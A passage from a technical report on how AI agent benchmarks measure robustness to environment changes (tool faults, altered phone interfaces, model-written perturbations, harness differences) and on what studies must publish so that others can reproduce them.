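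Their environment-robustness protocol comes in three levels of severity. The mild version changes only naming conventions. The medium version, which they used, also changes dates, times and numbers and wraps each tool's response in an extra layer. The severe version adds abbreviations and irrelevant text, and nests the data differently. In τ-bench, the agent must call tools with the new parameter names, but the software translates these back before running the tool, so the rules stay the same.

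The score is the accuracy after the change divided by the accuracy before it, with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 60% to 57% scores 0.95, while one that rises from 60% to 66% scores 1. The cap hides improvements and biases the average slightly downwards, because when a change has no effect, an unlucky run still lowers the score but a lucky run can't raise it above 1.

Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and somewhat lower, but still high, on GAIA. Rephrasing the instructions separated the models much more clearly. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their changes cover only some of what agents meet in practice and leave out database migrations and new interface versions.

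The GAIA version also mixes environment robustness with prompt robustness. One example puts a question about the population of Paris in lower case, rewrites the date and adds "please" and "thank you". These edits change the user's request, and the study measures robustness to such changes separately, as prompt robustness.

A second protocol makes tools fail. The software triggers a fault in 20% of calls and draws its type from a published distribution:

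| Fault | Probability |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% |
| Server error | 25% |
| Rate limit | 20% |
| Network error | 15% |
| Incomplete response | 5% |
| Unreadable response | 3% |
| Empty response | 2% |

Most models also scored near the maximum here, but the agents may have encountered few faults. In the printed pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%, so 0.2 × 0.105 = 2.1% of calls would return a fault to the agent. An agent making 20 calls would have a 65% chance of encountering no faults. According to the accompanying text, the agent does the retrying, which would be a much harder test. Another group would need the code to know which version produced the scores.

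### AndroidReality

Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, test agents that operate an Android phone. They start from the 116 tasks of AndroidWorld, an existing benchmark, and insert software between the agent and the simulated phone. It can introduce 24 types of change in three categories:

- *State* changes alter what the agent sees, for example through larger text, a dark theme or landscape orientation.
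- *Action* changes delay the agent's taps, drop them or freeze the app.
- *Transition* changes insert an unexpected screen, such as an advertisement, a permission request or a notification.

Each task has one fixed change, the same for every agent. According to their protocol, Liu and colleagues ran eight open models once on each task's original version and once on its changed version. They allowed 20 times as many steps as a person needs, so an agent had plenty of steps to close a pop-up. The table shows the success rates of the six GUI-Owl models.

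| Model | Original | Changed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.8% | 48.3% | 15.5 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 64.7% | 41.8% | 22.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 48.7% | 26.3% | 22.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 43.1% | 29.7% | 13.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.9% | 37.1% | 19.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 67.7% | 43.1% | 24.6 |

The study reports drops of 13 to 36 points across all eight models. UI-TARS-1.5-7B has the largest drop, but its original score appears to come from the paper that introduced the model, since the results imply the same 64.2% in all three categories. Part of that drop may therefore come from differences between two laboratories' set-ups. For the other UI-TARS model, the same calculation gives a drop of about 7 points, below the reported range.

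The evidence for a general decline is convincing. If a change reverses the outcome of 30% of tasks, a drop measured on 116 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points, so even the smallest drop in the table is more than twice its standard error. But most of the differences between the models' drops could be due to chance.

Results for single types of change are much less certain, because 24 types share 116 tasks, or about five each. Message notifications lowered the average success rate of the six GUI-Owl models from 73% to 13%, and that of GUI-Owl-1.5-32B from 100% to zero. The individual models' success rates are all multiples of 20%, which suggests five tasks. Liu and colleagues also singled out notifications because they had hurt all six models. The dark theme sharply lowered the success rate of GUI-Owl-1.5-32B but raised that of GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, and Liu and colleagues suggest this difference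 may reflect the particular tasks.

Comparisons between categories have a related problem. Liu and colleagues conclude that state changes cause the largest and most uniform drops and action changes the smallest. But GUI-Owl-1.5-8B lost the least from state changes (14 points, compared with 20 from action changes and 26 from transition changes). The categories also use different tasks. Before any change, GUI-Owl-1.5-4B solved 55% of the state tasks but only 32% of the transition tasks, so its score on the transition tasks could not fall as far. Testing every type of change on every task would remove this difference, but it would take 2,784 runs per model instead of 116.

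Action changes may also have had little effect because some never happened. The software drops each action with a probability of 8%, so a ten-action task has a 43% chance of running with no dropped actions. When an action failed, agents often recovered by trying it again, although some carried on as if it had worked.

### Random draws, fixed lists and edits by language models

Both studies use a list of changes written by hand, and use random numbers mainly to decide when a fault or delay occurs. A new seed would move the dropped taps to other steps without producing a new kind of change. Dannenhauer and colleagues instead proposed generating the perturbations themselves at random.

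*ToolRobustBench* (2026) similarly replaces the names of tools with aliases or obscure identifiers and rewrites their descriptions, at several levels of severity. Its main experiments use 16 tools drawn from a set of 40 using a published seed. The seed makes the selection reproducible, but one draw from about 63 billion possible sets gives little evidence of how much the results depend on which tools were selected.

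Other studies ask a language model to write the changes. In *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), the model edits one of four targets: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier work or the tool descriptions. It removes information, adds irrelevant information or makes something incorrect. A second model checks that the edit affects only one target and that the task still has a solution. The 12 combinations of target and change are fixed, but the exact edits come from an unspecified distribution.

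Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, let the language model choose what to change as well. Their system, AGNI, changes tasks that agents solve by typing commands into a computer terminal. It works as follows:

1. A model solves the original task several times.
2. A second model looks for assumptions behind the successful attempts, for example that the agent can write files to a certain folder.
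3. A third model changes the computer so that one assumption fails, perhaps by making the folder read-only.
4. The system keeps the change only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted one works, and the model from step 1 can still solve the task at least once.

All three roles use GPT-5.5. Most of these changes alter what the computer does or permits, so they resemble T-SAL's rule changes more than a renamed parameter does. But AGNI searches for changes that break a known solution, so its results can't show how often an ordinary software update would cause an agent to fail.

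*AdaExploreBench* (2026) comes closest to random generation as this report uses the term. An agent decides how strongly to intervene in each of a series of cases. Each case consists of fields with stated numerical ranges and sampling distributions, and a hidden rule determines the best decision. The rule, which can change during an episode, might add up the evidence, require every condition to hold, require any one of them, or apply the factors in order of priority. A language model helped write the catalogue of fields, but once the distributions exist, a program can draw new cases from them.

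| Study | How it selects changes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues, formats | Fixed presets | Interface |
| Rabanser and colleagues, faults | Random draws with stated probabilities | Rules |
| Liu and colleagues | Fixed list, with random timing for some changes | Interface and rules |
| *ToolRobustBench* | Fixed types, applied to one random set of tools | Interface |
| Xu and colleagues | Fixed combinations, with edits by a language model | Mostly the information the agent receives |
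| Singh and colleagues | A language model's proposals, filtered by tests | Mostly rules |
| *AdaExploreBench* | Sampling distributions for cases, with constraints on rule changes | Rules |

### Is the agent brittle or the task harder?

An agent may succeed less often after a perturbation either because it is brittle, meaning that it fails although the new task is no harder than the old one, or because the perturbation made the task harder for any agent.

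Failure after a parameter is renamed is good evidence of brittleness because the agent has the same information and the same possible actions as before. For example, in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), an agent trained on recorded examples tended to call a renamed tool by its old name, even though the new name was in its instructions. An agent trained by reinforcement learning sometimes used the new name.

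Many of the changes to the phone are harder to interpret. A dropped tap forces every agent to take at least one extra action, and landscape orientation may push a button off the screen. The generous step limit helps, but Liu and colleagues did not test people or a program that knows the solution on the changed phone, and either test would have shown how much harder the tasks had become.

Liu and colleagues tested a remedy in which the model checks, before each action, whether it is stuck, whether its last action worked, whether something is blocking the screen and whether it is still on task. With these checks, GUI-Owl-7B's failures fell from 60 to 50 on the changed tasks and from 44 to 35 on the original tasks, so the gap between the two conditions narrowed only from 16 tasks to 15. The checks made the agent better at using a phone in general, but there is little sign that they made it more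 robust to the changes.

The types of change that Xu and colleagues used also differ in whether they alter what the agent has to do. Irrelevant information leaves the solution unchanged, so a failure suggests brittleness. When information is missing, the agent has to notice the gap and ask a simulated user to fill it, a step that the original task did not have. Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with all 12 combinations for every task.

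| | Original score | Changed score | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents (banking, consulting and law) | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% |
| Toolathlon (work across several applications) | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

For the five models with detailed results, the most damaging type of perturbation was irrelevant information on APEX-Agents and missing information on Toolathlon. The two losses look similar, but a larger share of the Toolathlon loss came from tasks that had become harder.

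On Toolathlon, the percentage losses for single models are sensitive to small differences in the original scores, which were low. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 7.1 after the changes, but GLM-5.2 lost 56% and Qwen3.8-Max lost 41%. GLM-5.2 had originally scored 16 and Qwen3.8-Max 12, a gap equivalent to one task out of 25.

Some effects of these changes do not appear in success rates. When one model, Hunyuan-3-High, succeeded despite a change, it used 73% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on average. The median hardly rose, so a few very long runs caused most of the increase. False descriptions of tools lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool, probably because the tool still ran and the agent received no error message.

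Singh and colleagues come closest to separating the two causes. They test each agent on the original task, on the changed task without warning, and on the changed task with a description of the change but no advice on how to handle it. Suppose an agent solves 80%, 50% and 70% of tasks in these three conditions. Its score falls by 30 percentage points without warning, and the description recovers 20 of them, so two-thirds of the loss comes from failing to work out what changed. The other 10 points could be lost because the changed task is harder, or because the agent can't adapt even when it knows about the change.

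The study tested seven models on three sets of tasks. Changing the environment lowered average scores by 31, 26 and 17 points, and describing the change to the agents recovered a substantial part of the loss. Weaker agents often saw evidence of the change but repeated the approach that had failed. The test may favour GPT-5.5, because the system kept only tasks which that model had solved at least once. Also, an agent that would have used a different strategy from the start may not have needed to adapt.

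The results also show that a model's robustness on one test is a poor predictor of its robustness on another. On Singh and colleagues' first set of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest drop of the seven models, 15 points. In Xu and colleagues' study, it had the largest percentage loss of the ten models on APEX-Agents, falling from 88 to 47.

### The model and its harness

The two studies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash also used different *harnesses*. A harness is the software a model needs to act in its environment, and it includes the instructions, tools, memory and limits on time or steps. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and its harness together.

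ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, shows how much the harness can matter. An agent plays unfamiliar games and has to discover their rules and goals by playing. The games have no original version for comparison, so the benchmark is not a perturbation test. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for the same model in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The provider adapter uses features designed by OpenAI, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long histories instead of leaving the model to manage them through its notes.

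| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores, 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, are the best result in each. They come from different reasoning-effort settings, but when the settings matched, the gap was still 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. With the adapter, the model scored higher with no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness.

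OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) criticises the official harness used at the time, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its products do.

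OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its explanation is plausible, since an agent that forgets its reasoning has to work out the game again at every step. ARC Prize also has a sound reason for keeping a standard harness, because it wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It now publishes both results.

Comparing scores from the adapter with scores from the standard harness can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes this mistake in many reports, including TNW's own, which compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. Astra's best score in the standard harness was 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

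A perturbation test can go wrong in the same way. If researchers use one harness before a change and another after it, a 36-point difference between the harnesses could hide the effect of the change or create a false one. Even with a single harness, the result may not apply to others. For example, a harness that converts all parameter names to one style would make any model look robust to renamed parameters. A harness that deletes old messages might stop an agent from noticing that a tool has begun to behave differently. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark and acknowledge that others could give quite different results.

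### Declaring the candidate and the conditions

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that researchers must make two decisions before running a test. The first is the *candidate boundary*, which defines what they are comparing, such as a model alone or a complete agent with its instructions, memory and tools. The second is the *condition policy*, which states whether they will hold everything outside that boundary fixed, match it as closely as possible or vary it on purpose.

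They argue that the same benchmark scores can support different claims, depending on the study's design. If two models score 62 and 58 in the same harness, the scores support a claim about the models in that harness. If each model had a harness built for it, the scores support a claim about two complete agents. A claim about robustness requires a third design, in which researchers keep the candidate the same and vary conditions they listed in advance. Readers cannot tell from the scores alone which design was used, and any difference outside the candidate and the listed conditions could explain the result.

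The boundary also determines what counts as a perturbation. Changing an agent's instructions can test a model's robustness, because the instructions are outside the model, but if the candidate is the complete agent, the same change produces a different candidate. Astra's two scores at maximum effort, 62.7% and 98.6%, came from different harnesses. To someone studying the model, they show how much its performance varied between the two harnesses, while to someone choosing a complete agent, they are the results of two competing products.

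If researchers do not declare these choices in advance, they could make them after seeing the scores. A company could then treat its harness as part of the candidate when this raises the score, and otherwise as an outside condition.

Zhu and colleagues accept that declaring a harness does not make it neutral. Xu and colleagues ran all ten models in Codex CLI, a harness developed by OpenAI. This satisfies the rule that every model should face the same conditions, but OpenAI's model had the advantage of running in its own company's software. It also had one of the smallest losses on both benchmarks. Researchers could test whether the harness contributed to this result by repeating the original and changed tasks in a second harness and comparing each model's loss in the two.

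## Why do repeated studies disagree, and what must be published to prevent it?

Two laboratories that use the same harness can still get different results from the same perturbation study. They may interpret the written description of the perturbation differently, get different starting states from the same seed, run different versions of the simulator, or give the agent different amounts of memory. A published score doesn't show these differences, but a good record of how the study was run can prevent most of them and reveal the rest.

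### The eight SAIL-ON categories

SAIL-ON's researchers sorted changes into eight categories and used them to organise and schedule the programme. Holder and colleagues illustrate the final version of the categories with chess. Molineaux and colleagues give each category a formal test, a function that takes a sequence of T-SAL edits and a domain and returns true or false.

| Category | Example from chess | What the T-SAL test looks for |
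|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns | A new type of object, or a new property or starting distribution for objects, that affects play |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening | The same for agents |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | A changed precondition or effect of an action that the tested agent cannot perform |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions | A change involving a fixed property that links two or more entities |
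| Interactions | Capturing a piece also removes one of the agent's own | A changed action effect on a property that links two or more entities |
| Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns | A change to global properties, or to events and processes that depend only on these and on positions |
| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win | A new performance calculation |
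| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | A change to an event that depends on both a global property and something agents can affect |

SAIL-ON's groups worked from definitions in ordinary language and, according to Molineaux and colleagues, applied different standards. An agent differs from an object by having goal-oriented behaviour, but in its guidance the programme accepted that researchers would disagree about what this means and allowed random exploration to count as a goal. One group could therefore file a randomly wandering cow under Agents and another under Objects. The wider chess board could just as well be an Environment change, because it affects the whole game. Two studies may then report different success rates for "object changes" because they tested different things under that name.

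### Does doubling the blocks' speed count as an object change?

Molineaux and colleagues use the doubled block speed in cart-pole as an example of an object change. Their formal test has three steps:

1. *Does the sequence contain a suitable edit?* The edit can change the hierarchy of types, add a property or replace the generator for a property's starting values. The example replaces the generator for block velocity, so it passes.
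2. *Does the property belong to an object?* Block velocity belongs to a block, so it passes.
3. *Is the property relevant?* An action's precondition, an event's trigger, a process's condition or the performance calculation must use it, directly or through an axiom. None of the rules that Molineaux and colleagues print for cart-pole uses block velocity in this way.

Under the printed rules, the paper's own example therefore fails the test. The third step does not count the most obvious use of a velocity, which is to calculate how far a block moves. Suppose one programmer writes a process that always moves each block by its velocity multiplied by the elapsed time, and another adds the condition that the velocity is not zero. The blocks move identically in both versions, but doubling the speed is an object change only in the second, because its condition mentions velocity.

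Molineaux and colleagues list the push budget under Actions, but the test for that category excludes any action the tested agent can perform, and the tested agent pushes carts. According to their prose description, the budget belongs under Agents because it gives agents a new property that a precondition uses.

The other problem is that SAIL-ON's categories can overlap, although they were meant to be mutually exclusive. One example introduces a minimum distance between each block and cart, which passes the tests for both Relations and Objects. Agents in SAIL-ON's final phase had to name the category of a change, so an agent that answered "Objects" here could lose credit for an answer that the formal test accepts. An agent that has learned its own description of the world may also classify a change differently from a human, even if both descriptions fit everything the agent has observed.

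The formal tests are still an improvement, since a reader can find these faults in a formula but not in an unwritten judgement. Researchers can avoid depending on the categories if they publish the exact edits and the complete original domain, and use the categories as search labels. If they report averages by category, they should also publish the code that assigned the categories.

Molineaux and Dannenhauer's earlier formalism compared the original and modified environments directly instead of describing the edits between them. Molineaux and colleagues write that this approach leaves much less room for describing the same change in different ways. However, its classifications are harder to verify, and it doesn't cover intuitive categories like SAIL-ON's.

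### Can laboratories exchange perturbations as T-SAL text?

Publishing the edits is not enough, because T-SAL's executable notation has no exact semantics and two simulators can interpret the same text differently.

One example from Molineaux and colleagues is a "gravitational anomaly" that pulls on moving carts about four times per time unit. The formula for the strength of each pull includes DT, the length of a time step. T-SAL reserves DT for continuous processes, but the anomaly is an instantaneous event, so DT has no defined value there. If each laboratory inserts its own time step, a simulator with steps of 0.5 produces pulls 25 times as strong as one with steps of 0.02. The example also uses a distance function without defining it.

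T-SAL also cannot specify what an agent observes. A T-SAL file is therefore useful as a readable description of a change, but a study also needs to release working simulator code. Even a careful description can contain errors, as the conflicting versions of Mudworld's distance rule show. Some reports also omit changes, as the Monopoly study did with three of its twelve.

### How one extra object changes every later random draw

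Many simulators draw all their random numbers from a single sequence, or stream, so what each number is used for depends on how many the program has already drawn.

For example, a generator might place two blocks and then two carts between −20 and 20 by multiplying each random number by 40 and subtracting 20. A perturbation adds a third block, and the researcher keeps the same seed.

| Draw | Random number | Original environment | With a third block |
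|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | Block 1 at −16 | Block 1 at −16 |
| 2 | 0.55 | Block 2 at 2 | Block 2 at 2 |
| 3 | 0.80 | Cart 1 at 12 | Block 3 at 12 |
| 4 | 0.35 | Cart 2 at −6 | Cart 1 at −6 |
| 5 | 0.60 | Not used | Cart 2 at 4 |

The researcher meant to add one block but also moved both carts. If the agent's score falls, either change could be the reason. Rejection sampling causes the same problem even when no object is added, because a slightly different filter can change how many random numbers the program uses and shift all the later draws.

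The problem continues during the episode. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes it in epidemic simulations. Suppose a program draws one random number to decide whether person 1 becomes infected and, if so, a second to set the incubation period. If vaccinating person 1 prevents the infection, the program skips the second draw, and person 2 gets a different random number. This can change whether person 2 becomes infected, although the vaccine had no effect on person 2. Even a placebo changes the outcome if the program draws a number to check whether it worked.

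Researchers can easily test a robustness study with a placebo, a perturbation that draws random numbers but has no effect, such as a gust of wind with zero force. They add the placebo and rerun the same seed with a deterministic agent. If the score changes, the placebo's draws have changed the random numbers used elsewhere in the run. An unchanged score does not prove that those numbers stayed the same.

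A single random number stream doesn't bias the average over many independent seeds, as Buffalo and colleagues point out. But it weakens paired tests, sometimes substantially, because it makes the two runs in each pair less alike. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) aligned the random numbers in three epidemic simulations and, in some applications, needed less than a tenth as many runs for the same precision. These were disease models, so the saving for a robustness study could be quite different.

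### Named streams and stored scenarios

Klein and colleagues give each type of random decision its own stream, which the program derives from the seed and the decision's name. In the example above, one stream would place the blocks and another the carts. The third block would take the next number from the block stream, and the carts would stay at 12 and −6.

Even when each type of decision has its own random stream, adding a block can still change the existing ones. If the program placed the new block before the two existing blocks, both would move. Klein and colleagues therefore give every individual a numbered slot and always use the random number in that position. Individuals added during a run get a randomly chosen slot, so two newcomers occasionally share one and start with identical properties. A larger range of slots makes this rarer but requires more random numbers.

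Buffalo and colleagues go further and calculate each random number directly from the seed and a name for the event, such as "gust, step 200". The number does not depend on what happened earlier, so two agents in a paired test would face the same gust at step 200 even if they had acted differently until then.

The researcher still has to decide what counts as the same event. If a gust's name includes only the time step, an agent that switches carts meets the same gust on its new cart. If the name also includes the cart, the agent meets a different gust. Either choice can be reasonable, but two laboratories that choose differently will give their agents different tests.

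Saving each scenario's starting state as a file is simpler and protects the study from changes to the order of draws and to the random number software. Events during the episode still need named streams or event names, and the record should identify the generator algorithm, because different algorithms produce different numbers from the same seed.

### Simulator versions, time steps and rounding

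Stored scenarios produce the same episodes only if the simulator processes them the same way. The "gravitational jump" in cart-pole should happen when a clock passes 20. The clock first exceeds 20 at 20.02 with time steps of 0.02, and at 20.5 with steps of 0.5. Each jump resets the clock to zero, so the difference accumulates, and by the tenth jump the two simulators are almost five time units apart. Rounding can also trigger the first jump one step early, because a thousand steps of 0.02 may add up to slightly more than 20.

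Physics engines that calculate forces in parallel may add them in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Most of these differences are too small to matter until the agent makes a discrete choice. Suppose an agent balances a pole by always pushing towards the side the pole is leaning. If two runs calculate the angle as 0.0000001 and −0.0000001, the agent pushes right in one and left in the other, and the two episodes can then develop very differently.

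Version changes can affect scores more visibly. An older version of cart-pole ends after 200 steps, while the standard version ends after 500. If a perturbation would make the pole fall at step 300, the older version ends before the fall and gives the agent a perfect score. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents solve in a computer terminal, changed the time, processor and memory settings, fixed some tasks and removed those that had become too easy. Removing easy tasks lowers an unchanged agent's score. For example, an agent that solves all 20 easy tasks and 40 of the 80 others drops from 60% to 50%.

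The published record should include the simulator's source code and version, its time step, its number format and its rule for simultaneous events. A container, which packages a program with the other software it needs, can preserve most of this, but the processor or graphics chip may still differ. Researchers can check whether a simulation repeats exactly by running one scenario twice with the same recorded list of actions and comparing the final states.

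### Training seeds and baselines

Retraining an agent from published code may produce a different agent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, and divided the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly. Releasing the trained weights lets others test the same agent. A claim about the training method also requires the scores for every training seed, including the bad ones.

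When a metric depends on a baseline, as SAIL-ON's ratios do, the baseline's code, weights and raw scores should also be published. If a repeated study gets a different ratio, readers can then check whether the agent or the baseline changed.

### Language models that give different answers to the same prompt

At temperature zero, a language model's software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. Small rounding errors can prevent this because they depend on the order of calculation. In BF16, a 16-bit number format used for language models, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so calculating 256 + 1 − 256 from left to right gives 0, while 256 − 256 + 1 gives 1. Real errors are usually much smaller, but they can change which token is picked when two have almost equal scores.

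The order of such calculations can depend on how many requests the server processes together. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one prompt on Qwen3-8B at temperature zero. When the software processed eight copies of the prompt together, the answer differed from the original at token 58. The answer matched the original when the software processed 32 or 128 copies together, or when the prompt was among 128 mixed prompts. Other requests can therefore change an answer, but testing one prompt is not enough to estimate how often this happens. This affects agents especially, because one different token can change a tool call and everything that follows.

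*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied the type and number of graphics chips and the number of requests processed together. The results suggest that using more chips may make answers less repeatable. Using 32-bit numbers largely removed the problem, although they take twice as much memory as 16-bit numbers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that specially written software can also make answers identical regardless of which other requests are processed at the same time. It also cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by double-digit percentages between runs.

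Bjarnason and colleagues provide more direct evidence for agents. Even at temperature zero, their coding agents' overall scores had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points. If the standard deviation were exactly 1.5 points, two laboratories that each tested the same agent once would get scores more than 2 points apart about a third of the time. Some of this variation may come from the test environment rather than the model.

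### Hosted models that change or disappear

A company can change a model on its servers without changing the model's name. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) mentions earlier work that compared a model's outputs to detect whether a provider had switched to a cheaper or less precise version. Researchers could check for such changes by running a fixed set of prompts before and after a study. Since ordinary rounding can also change an answer, they would need to repeat each prompt and look for a consistent shift.

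Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that some agent software used with Terminal-Bench adjusts a model's reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator can neither see nor correct. A record that lists only the model's name would not include this change.

If a company withdraws the model behind an agent, nobody else can rerun that agent. Complete transcripts would still let others check the scoring, and saved environments would let them test new agents. Singh and colleagues built their tests with GPT-5.5, so if that model disappeared, another group could still use the finished tasks but could not create more in the same way. Researchers can protect a study's main finding by also testing a model whose weights anyone can download and store.

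### Memory limits that change the test

According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), computing resources alone changed a Claude model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 percentage points. The company ran the same model, tasks and harness in six resource configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no limit.

In the strictest configuration, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its resource allowance. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks in this configuration, 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% without a limit. The success rate did not change significantly between the strictest configuration and triple resources, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway.

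As resources increased beyond triple, errors fell by another 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4, so at least 2 points of the gain must have come from something other than fewer crashes. Extra memory let the agent use previously impossible solutions, such as installing large software packages. On one statistical task, some models first installed a standard set of data-science tools and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the necessary mathematics themselves. A tight limit therefore favours efficient strategies, while a generous one also lets strategies that use many resources succeed.

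The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software. With five times the baseline memory, the score was 1.54 points higher across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic tested several of its own models but did not rigorously test other companies' models. It also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because of traffic on its servers, but did not measure this.

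In a perturbation study, a resource limit can cause a drop in performance that looks like brittleness. If a perturbation leads an agent to run a larger program that exceeds the memory limit, the study records a failure even though the agent may have found a good solution. Researchers can detect this by using the same limits before and after the perturbation, counting stopped runs separately, and repeating those runs with more memory.

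Anthropic recommends specifying both the guaranteed resources and the higher level at which the system stops a task. Benchmark designers should choose the two levels so that scores are nearly the same at both. Terminal-Bench 4.0 follows this approach, and its developers report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and match.

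### Three levels of repetition

Another group can repeat a study in three ways, and each answers a different question.

| What the group uses | If the results agree | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The same stored scenarios | The published materials produce the published result | The agent, simulator, computers or scoring differ, or the agent varies between runs |
| New draws from the same generator | The result does not depend on a lucky set of draws | The original sample was too small or unrepresentative, or one of the causes above applies |
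| A generator rebuilt from the description | The result does not depend on the original generator's code | The description is incomplete, either program has an error, or the result depends on an unstated detail |

A repeat that uses the stored scenarios is a reproduction, and the other two are replications. Reproductions and replications need different standards for agreement. For example, a study might average an agent's scores, which range from 0 to 1, over 50 perturbations with ten starting states each. In this example, the variance is 0.04 between perturbations, 0.01 between starting states and 0.01 between runs.

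With stored scenarios, the two averages can differ only because of variation between runs. The standard deviation of their difference is √(2 × 0.01/500) = 0.006, so 95% of repetitions should agree to within about 0.012. With new draws, the perturbations and starting states vary too. The standard deviation rises to √(2 × (0.04/50 + 0.02/500)) = 0.041, so 95% of repetitions should agree to within about 0.08. A difference of 0.05 would therefore be ordinary with new draws, but strong evidence of a problem if the scenarios were stored. If the agent and simulator are deterministic, stored scenarios should give identical scores.

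If the description is complete, a generator rebuilt from it should meet the same standard as new draws. The group can check this before testing any agents by comparing the scenarios. For Mudworld, a generator based on the prose would produce journeys averaging 2.6 moves, while one based on the formula would produce journeys averaging 2.1. With 100 scenarios of six journeys from each program, this difference would be about nine times its standard error, so the mismatch would be obvious.

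When a replication fails, the group should test the agent on the original study's stored scenarios. If these reproduce the original result, the agent and simulator probably work as before, and the group can look for the cause in the random draws or the rebuilt generator. Without stored scenarios, it can't tell these causes apart from a change in the agent or simulator.

### A release record for one study

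The following record is for an invented study of the push budget in cart-pole. The study compares two agents that do not learn during the test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Agent A keeps more of its score than baseline B when pushes are limited. The claim does not cover the method used to train A. |
| Original environment | Cart-pole with one cart. Complete T-SAL text and Python source code, version 1.4. |
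| Perturbation | Four edits: add a budget, require it for each push, reduce it by the force of each push, and set its starting value. |
| Distribution | 50 starting budgets drawn uniformly from the whole numbers 50 to 250. No draws discarded. |
| Category | Agents, by T-SAL's description in words. Not Actions, because the tested agent performs the pushes. |
| Starting states | Ten per budget, 500 in total, all saved. The same 500 states without a budget provide the scores before the change. |
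| Random numbers | NumPy's PCG64DXSM algorithm, seed 4127, with separate streams for budgets and starting states. No random events during an episode. |
| Simulator | Time step 0.02, 64-bit numbers, one processor thread. Checks the budget before each push. |
| Observations and actions | Both agents see the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, but not the budget. They can push left, push right or wait. |
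| Performance function | Steps before the pole falls, divided by the maximum of 500. |
| Agents | Weights, training code and seeds for both. Each trained for 2 million steps without a budget. |
| Computing limits | 2 GB of memory guaranteed, stopped above 6 GB. No time limit. None of the 2,000 episodes stopped early. |
| Average scores | A: 0.92 before, 0.71 after. B: 0.90 before, 0.43 after. Scores for all 2,000 episodes included. |
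| Expected agreement | Stored states: identical scores. New draws: A's score after the change within 0.08, based on the variances from a pilot study. |
| Archive | One file with everything above, a container for running it and a published SHA-256 hash. |

For a language-model agent, the record would replace the weights and training details with the model's exact version, the dates of the runs, the provider, the reasoning settings and the complete harness. It would also include every transcript and the results of the fixed prompts used to check whether the model had changed. The entry for stored states would give a range of expected scores instead of a guarantee of identical ones.
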